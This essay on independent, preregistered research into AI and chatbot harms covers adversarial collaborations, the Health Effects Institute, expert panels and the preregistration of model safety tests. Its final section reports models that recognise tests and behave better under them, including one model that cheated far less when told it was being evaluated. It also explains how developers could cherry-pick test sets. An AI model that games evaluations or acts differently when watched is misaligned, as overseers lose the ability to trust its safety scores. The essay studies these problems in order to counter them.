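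The method can also work on politically charged questions. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025), researchers with competing views ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 people to test whether conservatives, extremists or neither were slower to change their beliefs in response to evidence. An earlier version was subtitled "The Answer Depends on the Question", which suggests that letting one side choose the question could skew the result.

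Nobody has shown that adversarial collaborations are less biased than other studies. Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None said that the results favoured the other side. Most thought the work was better than their usual research, but these are self-reports, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied. The case for using the method in mandated studies is mainly theoretical and rests on each side having a veto over the other's design.

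That veto doesn't correct assumptions both sides share, such as a focus on teenagers' habits instead of the product's design. Legislators still choose the study's subject.

### Who picks the opponents

An agency that picks both teams can pair a strong advocate of the answer it wants with a weak opponent. The Forecasting Research Institute found its worried group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. This was a practical way to find worried experts, but a different group might have shifted their views by a different amount. In a study of AI harm, somebody other than the agency should choose the teams. That person could start with researchers who have published conflicting findings and ask each side whether the proposed team represents it fairly.

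The leading advocates may decline to take part, perhaps because they suspect they would lose. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting their less prominent collaborators instead. They also report a participant's complaint that the format implies there are exactly two sides. A third group might believe that chatbots help most teenagers and badly harm a few. That group would need its own place in the design, because a study of average effects could miss both the benefit and the harm.

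An AI company is a poor choice of opponent. If it signs a statement about what would prove its product harmful, it may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit, whereas scientists can lose an argument and keep their jobs. The company's lawyers would probably accept only a test that the company expected to pass. The company could also threaten to leave and withdraw its data, which would defeat the rule that lets the arbiter continue with one side. Campaign groups that exist to restrict chatbots have the opposite interest and shouldn't serve as opponents either.

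Both kinds of organisation know things that academics don't, such as which features a company is about to change or which harms families report. They could comment in writing on the draft plan, and the arbiter could publish their comments. But the places should go to researchers who hold the relevant view and have no funding from anyone with a stake. Enough sceptics without company ties may be hard to find, because such ties are common in social media research.

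### When one side has little evidence

Giving two sides equal control makes sense only if both have a reasonable case. If a government had paired cancer researchers with defenders of cigarettes in 1990, the defenders would have controlled half the design and half the final discussion.

Researchers raised a similar complaint about Cogitate. According to The New York Times, 124 experts signed an open letter in September 2023 that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's core. The theory's supporters replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". Outsiders could hardly judge who was right, and an official choosing topics for a chatbot study would often have the same difficulty.

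One test of whether a question suits adversarial collaboration is whether each side can cite sound studies in its favour and name a result that would change its mind. Both sides probably can on the average effect of chatbots on loneliness. Nobody serious argues that a chatbot should encourage a suicidal teenager to harm himself, so in a study of that problem, good measurement matters more than including an opponent.

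A sponsor that opposes regulation could also use the method to manufacture doubt. Adversarial collaborations tend to end with both sides partly right, and a company could quote the sceptics' comments as proof that scientists disagree. The arbiter should therefore write the summary, begin with what both teams accept, and say how widely other researchers share each view.

### Time and money

Opponents take a long time to agree. Cogitate's organisers first met in March 2018 and published in April 2025. They spent about two years on design and test runs, lost time to the pandemic, and then spent nearly two years in peer review. Few legislatures would wait seven years. A government study of chatbots could be faster, because a survey or trial needs no brain scanners and the report needn't wait for a journal. Mellers and colleagues also advise agreeing deadlines in advance, because delays cause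 conflict. An agency could give the teams four months to agree on a plan and let the arbiter decide whatever they hadn't settled by then.

The teams also need paid time to argue, and most participants in the survey by Isch and colleagues found adversarial collaborations harder than ordinary projects. AI may make some of that work easier. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it to help opposing scientists. In a study of chatbots, the teams would have to consider who makes the AI they use.

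An agency could use adversarial collaboration only for the one or two questions that most affect the law, and commission the rest of the study in the usual way.

### A chatbot study by two opposed teams

Suppose one team believes that chatbot features such as memory of past conversations and messages urging users to stay make teenagers lonelier, while the other believes that lonely teenagers simply use chatbots more. The sceptics would insist on random assignment, because a survey can't easily separate the two explanations. The worried team would insist on including teenagers with depression and following everyone for at least six months.

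They could recruit existing users aged 13 to 17 and switch the features off for a random half. This would avoid exposing anyone to a feature they don't already use. If no company would cooperate, the researchers could offer two versions of their own chatbot, provided the teams agreed beforehand that it was similar enough to commercial ones.

Next they would have to agree on how large an effect matters. Suppose they choose 0.15 standard deviations on a loneliness scale, which is small for one person but important across millions. For a 90% chance of detecting it, they would need about 930 teenagers in each group at the end, which means starting with about 2,500 in total if a quarter dropped out. The margin of error would then be about 0.09 either way. An estimate above 0.09 would rule out zero effect, and one below 0.06 would rule out an effect as large as 0.15.

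Participants could also donate conversations, so that trained readers could check how the chatbots responded to any mention of suicidal thoughts.

| Measure | Counts against the worried team | Counts against the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loneliness after six months with the features on | Below 0.06 standard deviations | Above 0.09 |
| Replies to suicidal thoughts that encourage self-harm | Below 1% | Above 5% |

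Results between the two thresholds would count against neither team. The thresholds in the second row are only illustrations, and the teams would have to check that they could collect enough such conversations to tell 1% from 5%. Both teams should state in the plan that suicide is too rare for a trial of this size to detect an effect on it, so that nobody can later present a reassuring result on loneliness as proof that chatbots don't contribute to deaths.

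The budget should include one follow-up study for each team, as Mellers and colleagues recommend. If the features made no difference on average, the worried team might want to look only at the heaviest users. If the features did make teenagers lonelier, the sceptics might ask whether the effect lasts a year. Each team would have to write down its predictions before the arbiter released any more data.

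## Putting an independent body between the payer and the researcher

An adversarial collaboration needs someone other than the agency to choose the teams, pay them and appoint the arbiter. This could be an intermediary funder, which takes money from interested parties but chooses, supervises and publishes the research without their control. The reformed Dutch research centre does part of this, though it still belongs to the ministry whose policies it studies.

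Such a body's independence depends on where its money comes from, who sits on its board, who picks the researchers, who reviews their work and who can stop publication.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is an American nonprofit that funds research on air pollution. It began in 1980, after the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chief executives of vehicle companies looked for a way to produce research that both could trust. EPA typically pays half of HEI's core budget, and vehicle manufacturers the other half.

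The Health Effects Institute (HEI) explains in slides about its structure that the head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on HEI's board. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without consulting the sponsors, one to choose studies through open competition and the other to review the results. Separating these jobs is sensible because people who picked a study have a reason to defend it. HEI publishes all results, favourable or not, alongside the reviewers' commentary.

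The Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar sponsors' employees from both committees. Researchers who win funding must declare any relevant income above $3,000 from the previous three years. Sponsors' staff may still join site visits, review certain special reports if they have rare expertise, and comment on a draft call for research before HEI issues it. Commenting gives a company much less power than writing the questions would, but it is the most important of these roles, since the British survey suggested that governments influence research mainly when the questions are being set.

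### Re-analysing the air pollution studies

HEI's best-known project began with a dispute over two studies. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society's study covered 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found a difference of 17%. In 1997 EPA relied partly on these results to set its first limits on fine particles, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. Trucking groups said complying with the new air standards would cost their industry $45 billion a year.

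Critics reasonably objected that the researchers might not have adjusted enough for smoking or lack of exercise, and that they had measured pollution over only a few years. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality. James Ware, who was acting dean at the time, admits in Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012) that it also refused because nobody relished "a hostile group combing through your data".

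In April 1997 Ware asked HEI to organise a re-analysis, and the Cancer Society later added its own data. Both sides in the dispute funded HEI, so neither could easily dismiss it as controlled by the other.

#### Choosing the team and agreeing on access

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes the process. HEI's board appointed nine experts to oversee the work, none of them connected with the original studies. The experts held a workshop for 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, to find out what needed testing. Thirteen teams then applied to do the reanalysis. The experts considered whether applicants had done research to promote a position on the new limits, had worked closely with the original researchers, or had helped write EPA's scientific review. They chose a Canadian team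 led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

All parties signed an access agreement in March 1998, 11 months after Harvard's request. Its main terms were:

- Harvard and the Cancer Society kept ownership of their data;
- Krewski's team worked in a secure computing facility, and had to return or destroy its copies at the end;
- HEI's reviewers could examine the new team's data under confidentiality agreements, but nobody else could see the original records without the original researchers' written consent;
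- the original researchers could answer questions and publish comments, but took no part in the new analysis.

HEI also put the analysis plan out for public comment. Critics could therefore ask for a particular test without getting anyone's medical history.

#### What the team found

Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the published calculations. It then tried to make the results disappear.

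| Test | Effect on the link between fine particles and deaths |
|---|---|
| Repeat the original analysis | 28% instead of 26% for Harvard; 18% instead of 17% for the Cancer Society |
| Adjust for exercise, lung function and marital status | No material change |
| Rebuild the Cancer Society's pollution data from historical records | Essentially the same |
| Allow for falling pollution during the Harvard study | Much weaker, but still statistically significant |
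| Allow for similarities between neighbouring cities | Weaker, but still present |
| Adjust for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant | Weaker; sulphur dioxide was itself linked to deaths |

A team might have stopped after the third test if it favoured the original finding, or published only the last if it opposed it. The full set of tests supported the original finding that people died sooner in more polluted cities, but left more doubt about which pollutant was responsible. That doubt matters for regulation because a rule on particles and a rule on sulphur dioxide impose costs on different companies. HEI's reviewers added that the adjustment for neighbouring cities might have been too strong, and that no single study of this kind could prove causation.

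#### Who accepted it

The American Lung Association said the research "vindicates" EPA, according to Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA*. Glenn Keller, the head of the Engine Manufacturers Association, had not read the study but conceded that "certainly there is some connection". He asked instead whether there was a level below which particles did little harm. EPA's outside advisers later recommended relying especially on the Cancer Society study when estimating deaths, according to an agency document.

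Others were not persuaded. Fox News' 2000 column *The EPA's Secret Science* objected that the Cancer Society had used volunteers to question their friends and neighbours, and that nobody had verified the answers. This is a fair criticism of the original study, and no re-analysis could fully fix the problem. John Graham, a Harvard policy professor who approved of giving HEI the data, still wanted the data made public 15 years later. In 2013 the House Science Committee subpoenaed EPA for the data behind the Harvard study, as Physics Today's *Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data* reports. The committee's chairman said he would pass the data to independent scientists, although independent scientists had already spent more than two years working on them.

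The re-analysis also came too late for the decision that had caused the dispute, since EPA set its limits in 1997 and HEI published in July 2000. HEI had timed the work for EPA's next review, which makes sense for a rule that an agency revisits every few years. But a legislature that votes only once on a chatbot bill would need the intermediary in place before the study began.

### HEI's money in 2025 and 2026

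A sponsor that cannot choose the researchers can still stop paying. The accounts in the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) show a large shift in EPA's support.

| Income, year to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |

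EPA paid slightly more overall, but its grants for the air pollution programme fell by almost half. If all the industry money went to that programme, EPA's share of the combined EPA and industry funding dropped from 45% to 30%. The accounts contain no explanation for the fall. It may not have been a deliberate cut, because grant income can depend on when the recipient spends the money. Still, a sponsor can change what an intermediary studies by moving money between programmes, without interfering in any project.

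The Health Effects Institute (HEI) spent $2.5 million more than it received that year. The shortfall was in funds reserved for particular purposes. Its unrestricted reserves rose slightly to $2.1 million, enough to cover about seven weeks of spending. HEI was still operating normally in late 2026. Its *HEI Energy Publishes Two Investigator Reports* (2026) lists a job opening, a new round of research awards and a conference planned for April 2027. But E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reports that EPA has been breaking up its research office, so HEI can hardly count on the agency's support.

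In autumn 2025, EPA cancelled a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. According to NYU Law (2026), EPA gave no public explanation, and the cancellation ended the remaining work, including planned public consultation. The Academies had already released an advance copy of their report on how pollution and other stresses combine to affect health, so EPA could not suppress the findings. If EPA had cancelled a year earlier, the findings might never have been released.

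A legislature could reduce this risk by paying for the whole study at the start, or by charging companies a fee that officials cannot waive. The money should go into an account from which the agency cannot reclaim it if it dislikes an interim result.

### Expert panels that review the evidence

HEI pays for new research. Governments more often ask a panel of experts to assess what others have published, which raises the same questions about independence.

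| Body | Who pays | Who chooses the experts | Who decides the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Often the agency that wants the advice | The Academies | The committee, after outside review |
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the British government | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | The writers |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN and its supporters | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | The panel |
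| Climate panel's summary for policymakers | Governments | Scientists on its elected leadership, mostly from nominations | Governments and authors together, line by line |

#### The National Academies

A 1997 amendment to the Federal Advisory Committee Act sets the main rules for the Academies' committees. An agency may not use advice from a committee it managed or controlled. The Academies must publish the names of proposed members and let the public comment. They must try to exclude anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, but may appoint such a person if the conflict is unavoidable and they promptly disclose it. They treat a strong opinion differently from a financial interest, so a scientist who has argued for regulating chatbots may serve as long as the committee as a whole is balanced. Outside experts review the draft, and the sponsor has no right to edit it.

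These rules leave room for argument about what counts as a relevant conflict. *To Minimize Harms and Maximize Benefits of Social Media to Adolescent Health* (Lowry, 2023) summarises a report on social media and adolescent health that the Academies published in December 2023. A public health expert interviewed by Rutgers Today complained that two members of the report's committee had received industry funding and that only one member came from a school of public health. He also thought the committee had focused too narrowly on screen time. The funding doesn't show that the two members swayed the report, and his other complaints may matter more. A committee made up mostly of screen-time researchers may overlook how a product's design affects its users, even if none of them has taken industry money.

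#### The AI reports

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. Governments can therefore point out errors but not veto findings. The report relies heavily on one host government, which could stop paying for the writers' support staff.

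The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the first 40 members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their annual report must be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. Because the members do not negotiate the text with governments, political pressure is more likely to affect the choice of members than the content of the report.

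#### Line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report, which makes it hard for delegates to insert false claims. Delegates can still remove accurate findings. In 2014 they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary, though the figures stayed in the full report.

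Governments can't easily disown a summary they have approved. That benefit may justify this process for a treaty negotiation among nearly 200 countries, but it would be a bad choice for a mandated study of chatbots. The agency would gain a veto over the part that legislators read, and legislators don't need the agency's agreement before they act.

### Who is missing from the table

Sponsors can also influence an intermediary through its board. HEI's arrangement stops either EPA or the manufacturers from filling the board alone, but both might prefer members who avoid embarrassing anyone. The board has the final say on which studies go ahead. It generally defers to the scientists, but a different board might not. Long, staggered terms would help, as would a public record of every study the scientists recommended and the board rejected.

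Joint funding also leaves out people whom both sponsors would rather ignore. Suppose a state and several AI companies set up an institute to study children and chatbots. The companies have sold chatbots to the state's schools, and the state has praised the chatbots for saving teachers' time. Neither would be keen to find out whether pupils learn less when they use them. Parents and teachers might ask for such a study, but they would have no say in what the institute studies.

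HEI has partly addressed this problem with an advisory council on community health. In 2025 its members included a co-founder of the New York community group South Bronx Unite and other local organisers. The council advises HEI but does not control its budget. An AI institute could go further by letting groups such as parents, teachers and young people nominate some board members, and by reserving part of its money for questions that neither the state nor the companies proposed.

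#### Finding experts without ties

An institute may struggle to find experienced people with no company ties. HEI's rules may be a workable compromise. They ban sponsors' employees but handle other ties through disclosure and by keeping people out of particular decisions. For example, an expert who once took a small Meta grant could help choose a study of sleep but would leave the room when the committee discussed Instagram.

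Institutes can also recruit committee members from other countries and other fields. All 20 members of HEI's main research and review committees in 2025 worked at universities, seven of them outside the United States. The expert interviewed by Rutgers Today noted that people who work on tobacco and alcohol are used to weighing industry-funded research. They would need help from someone who understands chatbots, but that person could advise without voting.

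### Attempts to build one for AI and social media

Academics set up Social Science One in 2018 to give researchers access to data supplied by Facebook. Academics also led the project, and eight charitable foundations provided the first funding, so its money was more independent of Facebook than HEI's is of the vehicle makers. But researchers waited almost two years for the data, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. Several papers had come out before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, but outsiders had no other data to check against what it had sent.

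HEI had an easier task because the people whose work it was checking agreed to hand over everything. An intermediary for chatbot research would need a legal right to company data, because even with funding it would otherwise have little to analyse.

Common Sense Media, a children's nonprofit, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in 2026 to study the risks that AI tools pose to young people. Its starting budget is $20 million a year, according to Duffy's *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*. The money comes from philanthropists and from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest. Common Sense Media acknowledges that some funders make products the institute tests, but says it has complete editorial independence.

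Common Sense Media has given its funders' products some poor ratings. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that it rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude, Anthropic's model, "moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, but Common Sense Media was rating AI products before the institute existed, so the ratings are weak evidence of how the new money will affect its work.

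The institute's parent body also campaigns. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI jointly backed a California ballot measure on children's use of AI, after each had promoted its own version. The pressures from its campaigning and its company funding run in opposite directions and may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much. HEI is better protected because government money balances the companies' money and HEI does not campaign for the rules its research might support. The institute could gain some of this protection by having an outside body choose its reviewers and by publishing its funding agreements.

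Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Social Media Harm Abatement* that courts order social media companies to provide internal data, which outside public health experts would use to assess harm, especially to young people. A judge could adapt the plan for a settlement or a ruling against a company, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Social media harm abatement* (2025). A company could not withdraw from a court order as it could from a voluntary partnership.

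The proposal would cover only companies that had lost or settled a case, so the assessment might begin years after the harm. Such a loss may be less hypothetical than in 2025, since a California jury has now found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman. The families suing OpenAI could ask for similar terms in any settlement, and the records might then be available to researchers on a mandated study.

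## Committing in advance when the subject is an AI model

An independent body that funds a safety evaluation can require the testers to preregister it, but a registered plan proves less about a test of an AI model than about a study of people. Researchers can't know how a group of teenagers will answer a survey before giving it, whereas anyone can query a released model at any time. A tester could privately try fifty versions of a test, register the one that gave the wanted answer and run it again the next morning, and the report would still match the plan.

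Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, and the model really refuses 88%. On a random set of 100 requests, it would still pass about one time in three. If its developer tried five different sets, the model would have about an 87% chance of passing at least one (1 − (2/3)⁵). The developer could then register that set, and the model would probably pass again, because models tend to answer the same request in similar ways.

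Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer stops researchers from trying every version of an experiment. Vaccaro is replying to some economists who have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, as people's do. Depending on the version, the estimates drifted strongly towards the number, did not drift at all or drifted away from it. A researcher could even pick three models that happened to agree and present them as proof that the result was robust.

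### How far test conditions move a safety score

Safety scores are just as sensitive. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from.

| What the questions test | Good answers, multiple choice | Good answers, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Resisting the user's opinions | 33.7% | 53.3% |
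| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge, for comparison | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The models may not have behaved more safely in the open-ended format. Software scored the multiple-choice answers, while another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. But a sponsor that chooses the format usually chooses the scoring too. The choice can also change which model scores higher. On resisting the user's opinions, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple choice but lost by 60% to 75% in the open-ended format, so either company could truthfully advertise that its model came first.

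The software around a model can also affect its safety score. Companies often build a model into a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, has a second copy check its work or divides a task among several copies. In the main part of the study, Gringras tested six models with and without three scaffolds and scored 60,112 responses. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits each task into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points.

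Some of that fall came from the test and not the models, because splitting a question into parts usually left out the list of possible answers. When Gringras put the answers back, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and the fifth recovered none. The average also hid opposite effects. The same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting the user's opinions by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A regulator that tests a bare model therefore learns little about how safe it will be in a particular product.

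Gringras preregistered the main study. One registered prediction was that scaffolds would not affect accuracy on the questions about misconceptions, so the paper had to report that the third scaffold cut it from 83.5% to 64.2%. The paper also lists changes to the registered plan, such as adding a sixth model and using a different statistical method. But registration did not prevent a basic mistake. The questions first registered as a test of deference to the user turned out to measure factual knowledge, and Gringras had to add a new set.

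Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the six models tested and the main model Gringras used to build the testing software. With its results excluded, the third scaffold still lowered the average score by 5.6 points. Gringras nevertheless asks an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different model.

### Registering for the next model

A tester can't try out a test in private on a model that doesn't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, build a method on this. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and p-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Their concern is research that uses models as instruments, for example to sort thousands of documents into categories. The method has four steps:

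1. Develop the procedure on current models, with as much trial and error as necessary.
2. Register the exact procedure, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. Otherwise, researchers could reject models until one suited them. A rule can name families of models and set a maximum price, a minimum score on a standard test or a limit on unusable answers. It should also cover what happens if a new family appears. For their experiment, Thomas and colleagues accepted general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were listed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They excluded small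 and specialised versions, and any model that gave unusable answers more than half the time.

#### The mitigation rate

To test the method, Thomas and colleagues took settings that produced a false result on one model and checked whether they did so again on the next. A setting here is a combination of prompt, answer format and technical options. Let H(m, c) be 1 if setting c gives a false result on model m, and 0 if it doesn't. The mitigation rate is then

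(number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 and H(next model, c) = 0) ÷ (number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 and a next model to try).

For example, suppose companies release models A, B and C in that order, and a researcher tries three settings on each.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Setting 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Setting 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the five false results, setting 1 on model C doesn't count because no later model exists. Three of the other four disappear on the next model and only setting 2 on model A remains, so the mitigation rate is 3/4, or 75%.

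#### Two tasks with known answers

Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks in which they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models had to identify which of 100 peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was presumably none. In the other, models were given 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and had to pick the day with fewer calories in each pair. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. A researcher promoting a diet would want the models to pick the second day more often.

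The team tried 11 settings on 20 models. The last row of the table comes from counting every usable result they published.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% |
| What counts as a false result | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False results | 23 | 44 |
| Disappeared on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| False results as a share of all usable results | 12% | 24% |

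They also followed their own method, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven settings had given false results on the last model before registration, but six of them did not on Grok 4.20.

These figures are encouraging, but chance alone could easily produce a false result. Someone guessing at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Many of the false results on the diaries were therefore probably due to chance and unlikely to recur with another model. A setting that had misled one model misled the next in 27% of cases, hardly more than the 24% for all settings. On the reviews, which are more informative, a setting that had misled one model misled the next in 26% of cases, about twice the overall rate, so some settings do seem to mislead models repeatedly.

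The method is therefore good at removing lucky results, but there is less evidence that it would protect against a prompt worded to push every model the same way. When Thomas and colleagues had an imaginary cheat choose the most promising setting, the method still removed at least 60% of the false results. It also found real effects about as often as a second run on the same model did. Both tasks had only two possible answers, and the results may differ for more complicated tasks.

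Waiting for a newer model without registering anything wouldn't protect against false results, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave one in at least one setting, and a researcher could search for that setting. A dishonest researcher could also register many settings and report only the one that gave the result they wanted. Registries can make this harder by blocking near-identical plans and eventually making all plans public.

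Registering a plan to use the next eligible model released would suit a harm study in which a model reads donated chats and counts replies that encourage self-harm. The median wait for an eligible model was about ten days in the period the team studied, which would fit within almost any statutory deadline. But the method depends on the researchers having no early access to the model. A company can use its own model for months before release, so the rule should exclude models made by any company that employs or funds the researchers.

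### When a regulator needs an answer about one model

A regulator often has to decide about a specific model. For example, Forkast reports that the US government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for release in June 2026 under a voluntary framework for pre-release testing. A result on the next model would have come too late and concerned the wrong product. But a regulator can still have its testers commit to a plan before they get access to the model.

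The plan has to be detailed. In Vaccaro's template, researchers specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limits on length and retries, how refusals will be treated, and which model will judge the answers. Researchers who want to show that a result holds across several prompts or models must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. For a safety evaluation, the plan should also specify the scaffold, ideally the one in the product people will use. The testers can work out these details on older models.

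Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, describes a way to lock such a plan, called "irreversible pre-registration". Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass marks and judging programs in one file and computed its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Software then checked the file against the hash whenever someone saved a change to the project. "Irreversible" is a little strong, since the owner of a project can usually rewrite its history, so the testers should also give the hash to someone else before they get access. A matching hash shows that the plan hasn't changed, but someone could still have tried the test before the plan was locked.

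Zhang's software also stopped if a company supplied a different version of the model from the one requested. This is a sensible precaution, because Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses that came from an older Gemini model by mistake.

#### Sealed questions

Locking a study's plan in advance is of little use if the model has already seen the test. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and warned that models trained on more and more of the internet may have seen questions meant to be secret. Zhang avoided this problem by inventing worlds with their own physics, including one in which a steady push produces a steady speed instead of acceleration.

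An agency could have an outside body write the questions, publish a hash of them and keep them sealed until the test. But once the testers send the questions to a company's servers, the company could read them and train its next model on them, so the agency would have to use each set only once or run the model on computers that the company can't monitor. Secrecy also prevents critics from checking whether the questions are fair, so the agency should publish most of them after use. It could withhold any that would help someone build a weapon.

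#### A log of every run

Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before settling on a plan. Readers should know if researchers tried fifteen prompts, even though doing so isn't misconduct. Researchers report these numbers themselves, so a log kept by whoever runs the model would be more reliable. Before release, a company could give the testers a single account that records every request, and both sides could keep a copy of the log. Anyone could then count the runs and compare them with the report. A log is less useful after release, because a tester can open another account.

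The agency should also ask for the company's own log of test runs. A developer that runs a test forty times and reports only one good score misleads readers as much as an outside tester who does the same.

#### Thresholds and second teams

The testers should decide what counts as safe before they see any scores, and say how they will treat uncertainty. Suppose the law requires a model to refuse 95% of harmful requests, and it refuses 96 of 100. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%, so the company would say the model had passed and a critic would call the result inconclusive. If the plan requires the lower end of the plausible range to reach 95%, 96 of 100 fails but 965 of 1,000 passes. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety tests they reviewed relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, typically reported without such a range.

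Gringras registered in advance that average differences within two points would count as negligible. Two of the scaffolds lowered safety by a statistically significant 0.8 points. Without that threshold, a company could have called the drop trivial while a campaigner called it proof of danger.

A second team costs less for a safety evaluation than for a study of people, because it doesn't have to recruit participants. It should write its own prompts from a description of what the test is meant to measure. If it only reran the first team's program, it would probably get the same score, even if the first team had chosen the settings to produce that score. Where the two teams disagree, the agency should publish both results, as Yale did with the bone-graft reviews.

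### Models that recognise a test

All these measures restrict the people who run a test, but they don't stop a model from behaving differently because it recognises the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical tool could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, the tool would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time.

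A model can look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. In a quick and tentative experiment described in the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a test of behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If the same thing happened in an official evaluation, two honest teams using sealed questions could both report 7% and badly underestimate how often the model cheats in ordinary use.

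Safety tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description moved the score in the opposite direction from a wrong one. A regulator therefore can't correct for testing effects by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

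Companies' own reports don't settle how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such recognition appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of its audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, but that the company said little or nothing about how behaviour changed. Counting how often a model mentions being tested isn't enough either. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 did this in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but the lower rate may not mean that GPT-5.6 was less aware of being tested. Anthropic says that such awareness in its Mythos 5 model is "not always verbalized".

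More realistic tests should help. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes giving a new model the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how it continues them. The company has to supply those conversations, so an outside tester would need the same kind of data access as harm studies. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute used records of its own staff's work with a coding assistant to measure how well models could tell its tests from real use. A public agency can do this without asking a company for its users' data, although its staff's work may not resemble other people's.

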